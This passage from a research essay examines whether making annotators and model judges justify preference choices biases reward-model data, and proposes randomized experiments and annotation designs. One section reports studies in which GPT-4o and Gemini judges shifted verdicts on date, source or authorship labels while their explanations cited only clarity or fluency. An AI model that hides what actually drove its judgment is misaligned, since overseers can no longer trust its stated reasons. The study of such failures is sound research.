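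| Type of comparison | 0.6B, thinking off | 0.6B, thinking on | 4B, thinking off | 4B, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 64.0% | 83.0% | 95.1% | 96.1% |
| Difficult chat | 44.5% | 46.6% | 60.1% | 78.8% |
| Safety | 47.8% | 48.1% | 84.2% | 87.7% |
| Reasoning | 51.5% | 70.3% | 77.1% | 96.1% |

For the larger model, thinking helped most with reasoning and difficult chat. Writing out its reasoning did not make up for the smaller model's lack of ability, and its accuracy stayed below 50% on difficult chat and safety. On safety, a written rubric helped the larger model more than thinking did, raising its accuracy to 95.3%. The researchers' explanation is that safety judgments depend on specific rules, such as what counts as a proper refusal, which a rubric can state directly.

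Their verbosity test bears on the claim that explaining protects a judge from length bias. They took comparisons with verifiable answers and had another model lengthen the rejected response. The 4B judge's average consistency score rose from 73.9 without thinking to 83.5 with it. On difficult chat, the score rose from 59.5 to 71.9, so padding still affected many verdicts even with thinking.

This supports the second view, that having to give reasons makes a judge look past length. But the longer response in this test was known to be worse, and a judge that works out the right answer can reject a wrong one of any length. The checklist in the reply to the bereaved user contains no error, so the test doesn't show whether thinking would make a judge more or less likely to prefer it.

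Thinking mode also differs from a justification because the judge doesn't have to produce a case that a reviewer would accept. Its reasoning is closer to an annotator thinking aloud. Thinking aloud has almost no effect on people's performance, but thinking mode made a large difference here. A likely reason is that a person who says nothing can still think, while a model with thinking mode off has to give its verdict almost immediately.

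### Influences that explanations leave out

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, tested whether model judges' explanations include what influenced their verdicts. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compare 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative writing benchmark. They labelled each text with a supposed date or source, then swapped the labels and repeated the comparison without changing the texts.

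When GPT-4o compared two answers to a question, it chose the first 72% of the time if the labels dated the first to 2025 and the second to 1950. When the researchers swapped the labels, it chose the first 42% of the time. Labels naming the source also affected its choices. GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when the labels credited the first to an expert and the second to an unknown source, and 44% of the time with the labels swapped.

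Authorship labels also affected choices between stories. Gemini chose the first story 83% of the time when the labels attributed it to a human and the second to a language model, but 61% of the time when the labels were swapped. Dates made a difference of only four points, which could easily be chance in a sample of 100 pairs.

None of the explanations mentioned the labels, even though a date could shift GPT-4o's choices by 30 points in Marioriyad and colleagues' experiment. The judges instead cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness. This closely resembles Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people report a plausible cause when the real one is hidden from them. Counting what justifications mention can therefore miss a strong influence entirely, so the rarity of comments about empathy in HelpSteer2's justifications is weak evidence that empathy had little influence on annotators.

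A judge can legitimately consider an answer's date, because an answer from 1950 may be obsolete, but a judge that rejected an answer for that reason should have said so. The prompt for the questions may have discouraged judges from mentioning dates by telling them to consider correctness and clarity, and clarity was among the qualities they then cited. Annotation guidelines could have the same effect on people.

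The experiment doesn't show that explaining caused or worsened the bias, because the judges always had to explain. They also gave the verdict before the reason, so the reason could not have changed it. The researchers didn't check whether readers preferred the chosen stories. For creative writing, the results show that explanations can hide an influence on the verdict, but they don't show whether asking for explanations makes a judge's taste better or worse.

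### Training a judge to write people's justifications

Asking a finished model for an explanation is different from training it on explanations that people wrote. Wang and colleagues tested such training with HelpSteer2, and the model trained to write annotators' justifications scored slightly lower on RewardBench than the version trained on the verdict alone.

Both versions learned from choices that annotators had to justify, so the comparison shows how useful the justifications were for training. It does not show whether writing them changed the choices. If the requirement had moved many annotators toward the checklist, both models would have learned from the shifted labels.

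There are several possible reasons why the text didn't help. The average HelpSteer2 justification is roughly 100 tokens long, so if every token counts equally in training, the verdict is only about 1% of what the model learns to produce. The rest of the training teaches it to write like an annotator. Annotators who made the same choice also gave different reasons, so the model had to imitate many justifications it could not have predicted from the responses. And if some annotators were wrong about why they preferred a response, their justifications would teach the model a plausible explanation instead of the real one.

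The 1.9-point gap is small and comes from one dataset and one test, so it doesn't show that human reasons are useless for training. The EnGRICH system did better by using human critiques to learn which points a sound critique should cover, rather than imitating their wording.

Other judges have also improved after training on written feedback. Feng and colleagues tested M-Prometheus-7B, a judge trained on assessments and comparisons in several languages. It was inconsistent on 52.8% of hard pairs, compared with 81.5% for its base model. However, training a judge to reason did not always help. JudgeLRM-3B, trained with reinforcement learning to reason about its verdicts, was inconsistent on 75.7% of hard pairs, up from 68.7% for its base model. Feng and colleagues blame biases in its training data. They had no versions of these judges trained on the same verdicts without the explanations,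 so they could not isolate the explanations' effect.

### Why model judges are only an analogy

Not being asked for an explanation limits a model judge more than an annotator. A model that may write only "A" or "B" loses most of its opportunity to work through the comparison, whereas an annotator can still reread both replies, check a fact and change her mind. If explanations greatly improve a model's verdicts, the benefit could therefore come from the extra reasoning, which people can do anyway. Some judges in the study by Feng and colleagues, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, are also designed to reason before answering, so telling them not to explain may have removed only the visible part of their reasoning.

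Model judges also don't face most of the pressures that people face when justifying a choice, such as being paid per pair, getting tired, and worrying about a reviewer. Experiments with model judges can show that asking for reasons changes their verdicts, but not whether a human annotator would pick the longer reply because that choice is quicker to justify.

A model judge also lacks the kind of reaction at issue in the first view. In the poster experiment, the harm was that people ended up with a poster they liked less once they had stopped thinking about reasons. A model judge doesn't keep what it chooses, and its verdict on a condolence message is useful only to the extent that it predicts how a reader would feel.

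Where models and people behave alike, the models may have partly learned the behavior from people. Models are trained on human writing, and often on human preferences as well, so they may have picked up both a preference for detailed answers and the phrases people use to defend it. Finding the same bias in a model judge is therefore weaker confirmation than finding it in a second, independent group of people.

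Agreement with human annotators is also harder to interpret as a measure of success when the labels are preferences. In Badshah and Sajjad's study, higher agreement was a good sign because the annotators were checking answers against a reference. But suppose annotators chose the reply with the checklist because they could defend that choice, and a model judge also switches to that reply when it has to explain its verdict. The judge will then agree with the annotators more often, even if the bereaved user would have preferred the other reply.

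## How to test the effect and collect justifications with less risk

An annotator who judged the same pair twice would remember her first choice, so an experiment on people has to compare groups. Researchers would randomly assign annotators to one of four versions of the task:

- The choice-only group picks a response and moves on to the next pair.
- The choice-first group picks a response, can't change it afterwards, and then explains it.
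- The reasons-first group writes down reasons and then picks.
- The unrelated-writing group reads both responses, writes a text of similar length about something else, such as a recent holiday, and then picks.

If slower, more tiring work is enough to change people's choices, the unrelated-writing group's choices should change. But people in that group are describing a holiday, not rereading the responses. If the reasons-first group chooses better, the cause could be the extra reading or the explaining. To tell these apart, the study would need a fifth group that had to reread the responses without writing.

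Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) ran a similarly structured study in *Annotation Sensitivity*. They randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of a task in which they marked tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. The versions differed only in how they divided and ordered the questions. Annotators marked 51.6% of tweets as offensive when both questions appeared on the same screen, and 59.0% when they checked all their tweets for offensive language before starting on hate speech. Annotators didn't have to justify their labels, but the result shows that a small change to a task can shift labels by several percentage points.

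Each person should stay in one group, as in that study, because a habit of looking for reasons could carry over from one pair to the next. Researchers should also count how many people quit each group, since a writing requirement may improve the labels just because careless annotators quit.

### Which pairs to use

Some pairs should differ only in length, formatting, citations or hedging. When length differs, the longer response should add only padding. When citations differ, some of the added links should be irrelevant, because annotators who read more closely should stop rewarding them.

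Other pairs should differ in a quality that is hard to name. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) offers 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese that trained experts scored for creativity, style and emotional effect. Its developers first removed responses with factual errors, serious grammatical mistakes or clear departures from the prompt. They kept a pair only if at least two of three experts agreed on which text was better and the scores differed by at least one point on a four-point scale.

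The developers excluded pairs with large differences in length, but the preferred English texts still varied in length about three times as much as the rejected ones, so researchers should use the pairs most closely matched in length. The experts also had to pass a test in which they justified their critiques, so their choices may favor qualities that experts can explain. For condolence messages, researchers would do better to ask bereaved people which message they would rather receive.

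### What each view predicts

The table shows how the reasons-first group should differ from the choice-only group on each view.

| Measure | Justifying distorts choices | Justifying improves choices | Biases come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices of the padded version | More | Fewer | About the same |
| Choices of the version with irrelevant citations | More | Fewer | About the same |
| Choices of the text experts prefer for its style | Fewer | As many or more | About the same |
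| Agreement with the same person's later choice, made without giving reasons | Lower | Higher | About the same |
| Policy trained on the labels | Longer and less tactful | Less padded and at least as tactful | Similar |

The unrelated-writing group should resemble the choice-only group on all three views. Annotators in the choice-first group submit each choice before writing about it, so any difference from the choice-only group must come from knowing that they will have to explain it or from a habit formed on earlier pairs.

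Asking annotators for reasons may well help on questions about drug interactions and hurt on condolence messages. Researchers should therefore report results by type of prompt, since an average could hide both effects.

### How many annotators it would take

Suppose the choice-only group picks the padded version 50% of the time and the reasons-first group picks it 53% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this shift is worth about 0.12 points of reward. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level, each group needs about this many independent judgments:

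(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.53 × 0.47) / 0.03² ≈ 4,350

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

Judgments by the same person aren't independent, because someone who likes long answers will tend to pick them repeatedly. The intraclass correlation measures this similarity, and is 0 when one person's judgments are no more alike than those of different people. If it is 0.02 and each annotator judges 50 pairs, the requirement grows by a factor of:

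1 + (50 − 1) × 0.02 = 1.98

Each group then needs about 8,600 judgments, or 173 annotators. This is realistic, since Kern and colleagues collected about 9,000 annotations for each version of their task. The correlation of 0.02 is an assumption to check in a pilot study, because at 0.05 each group would need about 15,000 judgments.

All of these judgments have to be about length. If each annotator's 50 pairs are split equally among length, formatting, citations, hedging and hard-to-name qualities, each group needs about 514 people to detect a three-point shift in any one category. The four groups would then make about 103,000 judgments in total. A team willing to miss shifts smaller than five points would need about 185 people per group.

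A large sample could also provide evidence for the third view. With 8,600 judgments about length per group, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 2.1 points on either side of the measured difference. If the groups made the same choices, researchers could rule out a three-point shift, which a small study with the same result couldn't do.

### What to measure

The most useful measure is the ratio of feature weights, because developers can easily correct for a change that scales all the weights equally but not for a change in their ratio. Suppose the choice-only group picks the padded version 55% of the time and the text with the better style 65% of the time. The Bradley-Terry differences are 0.20 and 0.62, so length has about a third of the effect of style. If giving reasons only reduces random mistakes, both differences might grow by half, raising the percentages to 57% and 72%. People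 would choose padding more often, although its weight relative to style hadn't changed. If both percentages were instead 60% in the group that gives reasons, length would matter as much as style.

It helps to use padded versions that the choice-only group picks about half the time. If annotators who justify their choices pick them 53% of the time, that would mean they had started to favor length, because making fewer random mistakes can't shift an even split.

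For the second measure, annotators in every group would see some of the pairs again a few weeks after the first task and say, without giving reasons, which response they would rather have received. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend small sets of repeated items as an inexpensive check on preference data. People often change their minds even when they aren't asked for reasons, so the study needs the choice-only group to show how often this happens.

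Defending a response may also affect the later judgment. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites research in which experimenters secretly switched which of two faces a person had chosen, and the switched preference carried over into later choices. If justifying a response has a similar lasting effect, annotators could agree with their earlier choices only because they had defended them. Researchers should therefore also collect judgments from new readers who have never had to justify a choice.

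Finally, researchers should train a reward model and a policy on each group's labels. They should use ordinary pairs for training and keep the edited pairs for measurement, because a few hundred pairs that differ only in formatting can give a reward model a strong bias. Labeling the ordinary pairs adds to the cost. HelpSteer2 has 9,125 pairs, so a usable reward model might need several thousand per group.

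The reward model's accuracy won't be enough to compare the groups. When Wu randomly reversed 10% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing 30% did far more damage when the affected pairs were close ones, where having to give reasons should change the most choices.

Wu also found that random errors can make a reward model rely more on length. The correlation between reward and length was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.39 after half of them were reversed, which left no information about quality in them. Noisier labels from one group of annotators could produce a wordier policy even if that group cared no more about length than other annotators. Researchers therefore need to measure annotators' choices and the policy's behavior separately.

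Researchers also shouldn't judge a policy by its own reward model. In Wu's best-of-n test, a reward model trained on pure noise gave its selections higher scores as it had more responses to choose from, but a model trained on the original labels scored those selections no better than random ones. People should compare the policies' responses without knowing which group's labels produced them.

### Fixing the choice before asking for reasons

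Teams that need justifications now can't wait for such an experiment. The simplest precaution is for the software to lock the choice before it opens the text box. This takes almost no effort, and it prevents an annotator who can't explain why she likes a short reply from switching to one with a checklist because that choice is easier to justify.

Asking for the justification after the choice may not help much once annotators expect it, because before choosing they can look for a response they will be able to defend. The first pair could in principle provide a test, if annotators haven't yet been told about the justification. But with 173 people per group, first choices alone would reliably detect only shifts of about 15 percentage points or more.

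Locking the choice also doesn't guarantee that the justification is accurate. Wu asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI responses and justify each choice on a separate page. On four pairs per person, the page secretly presented the rejected response as the one they had picked. Participants noticed only 9% of these swaps, and their justifications for the swaps they missed were about as long as genuine ones and took about as long to write. One participant chose an answer connecting Lucifer with the planet Venus, was then shown the other answer, which says that Lucifer is a planet, and praised it as specific and accurate.

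The page showed only one response, which made swaps harder to notice, and some justifications still described the response the person had actually chosen. Annotators should therefore see both responses while they write, with their choice clearly marked. Even then, a justification may better explain why someone could prefer a response than why this annotator did.

Wu's recommendations include having annotators state their criteria before they choose, which might make their preferences more stable. On the first view, this order is the riskiest. The reasons-first group would test both expectations.

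### Asking for reasons only sometimes

A project can also ask for reasons on a random subset of pairs, telling the annotator whether a pair is included only after she has chosen a response. If she expects to explain one choice in ten, she saves little work by choosing the response that is easier to explain. The project pays for much less writing but gets fewer explanations to check or train on.

Community Alignment partly follows this approach. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, annotators had to justify 28% of their choices in the main phase of data collection. The project paid them by the hour, so taking longer to explain a choice didn't lower their pay. It also told them to rely on their own opinions and disregard what the company might value, which should reduce the pressure to choose what a reviewer would approve of.

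However, all annotators had first completed ten training tasks in which they justified every choice, so they may already have formed the habit of looking for reasons. The project also removed people who repeatedly gave poor explanations, which could exclude annotators who have good taste but struggle to describe it. Everyone had to write in English so that auditors could check the explanations, even those judging responses in Hindi or Italian. This may have made tone, which is already hard to describe in one's first language, even harder to explain.

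Requiring reasons for some choices may also affect the choices that annotators don't have to explain, so a project would learn more by randomly selecting a small group of annotators and never asking them for reasons, even during their training. The experiment would then continue as part of routine data collection.

### Having a second person write the reasons

Another option is to have one annotator choose and a second explain the choice, so that the first has nothing to write. But the project then has to pay both annotators to read the responses, and the second can only guess what the first liked.

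Such guesses would probably look convincing, since Wu's participants wrote plausible justifications for responses they had rejected. The guesses could still help train a model judge to recognize strengths and weaknesses, but they are less useful for finding out why people prefer what they do. If the second annotator can't find a reason, the project should check the label but shouldn't discard it automatically. Otherwise, the dataset will keep only choices that somebody can defend, which brings back the bias the design was supposed to prevent.

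The first annotator also shouldn't see anyone else's reasons before she chooses, because people changed their judgments when Palta and colleagues showed them arguments. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a project on how AI agents handle personal information, takes this precaution by showing annotators an AI-written comparison of the two responses only after they have submitted their own choice and explanation.

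### Accepting "I cannot say why"

Letting annotators leave a choice unexplained gives them less reason to change it, but also makes it easy for careless annotators to skip the writing. Ghafouri and colleagues note that adding "I don't know" to a survey can change the distribution of answers dramatically, so a project should expect many annotators to leave choices unexplained.

Current rules, such as HelpSteer3's ban on vague statements, tend to discourage such an answer. *PrivacyAlign* uses a language model to audit explanations, with instructions to treat vacuous prose as a fault. But its annotators are allowed to mention a reaction by writing about what would feel invasive to the person concerned.

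As a compromise, annotators who can't explain a choice could mark the sentence that influenced them most. This takes some effort and shows that they looked at the text, but someone who chose a reply for what it leaves out may have nothing to mark. The project could also show annotators some unexplained pairs again a few weeks later. If they repeat their choices about as often as they do on explained pairs, "I cannot say why" probably reflects a real preference.

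### Matching pairs on length

If both responses are about equally long, an annotator can't choose one because it is longer, even if she has to justify her choice afterwards. Developers can generate several responses and pair those of similar length, though they will have to discard some or generate more. This doesn't change the annotator's task.

Matching responses by length leaves differences in headings, citations and disclaimers, and annotators who need something to write may mention these more often when they can't cite length. It also removes evidence about when people need a longer answer. A reward model trained only on matched pairs would learn little from annotators about length, so a few poorly matched pairs or the base model's existing tendencies could determine how it scores long responses. Matching only some of the pairs is safer. The matched pairs would be most useful for requests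 such as the bereaved user's, where annotators could compare two short replies that differ mainly in tact.
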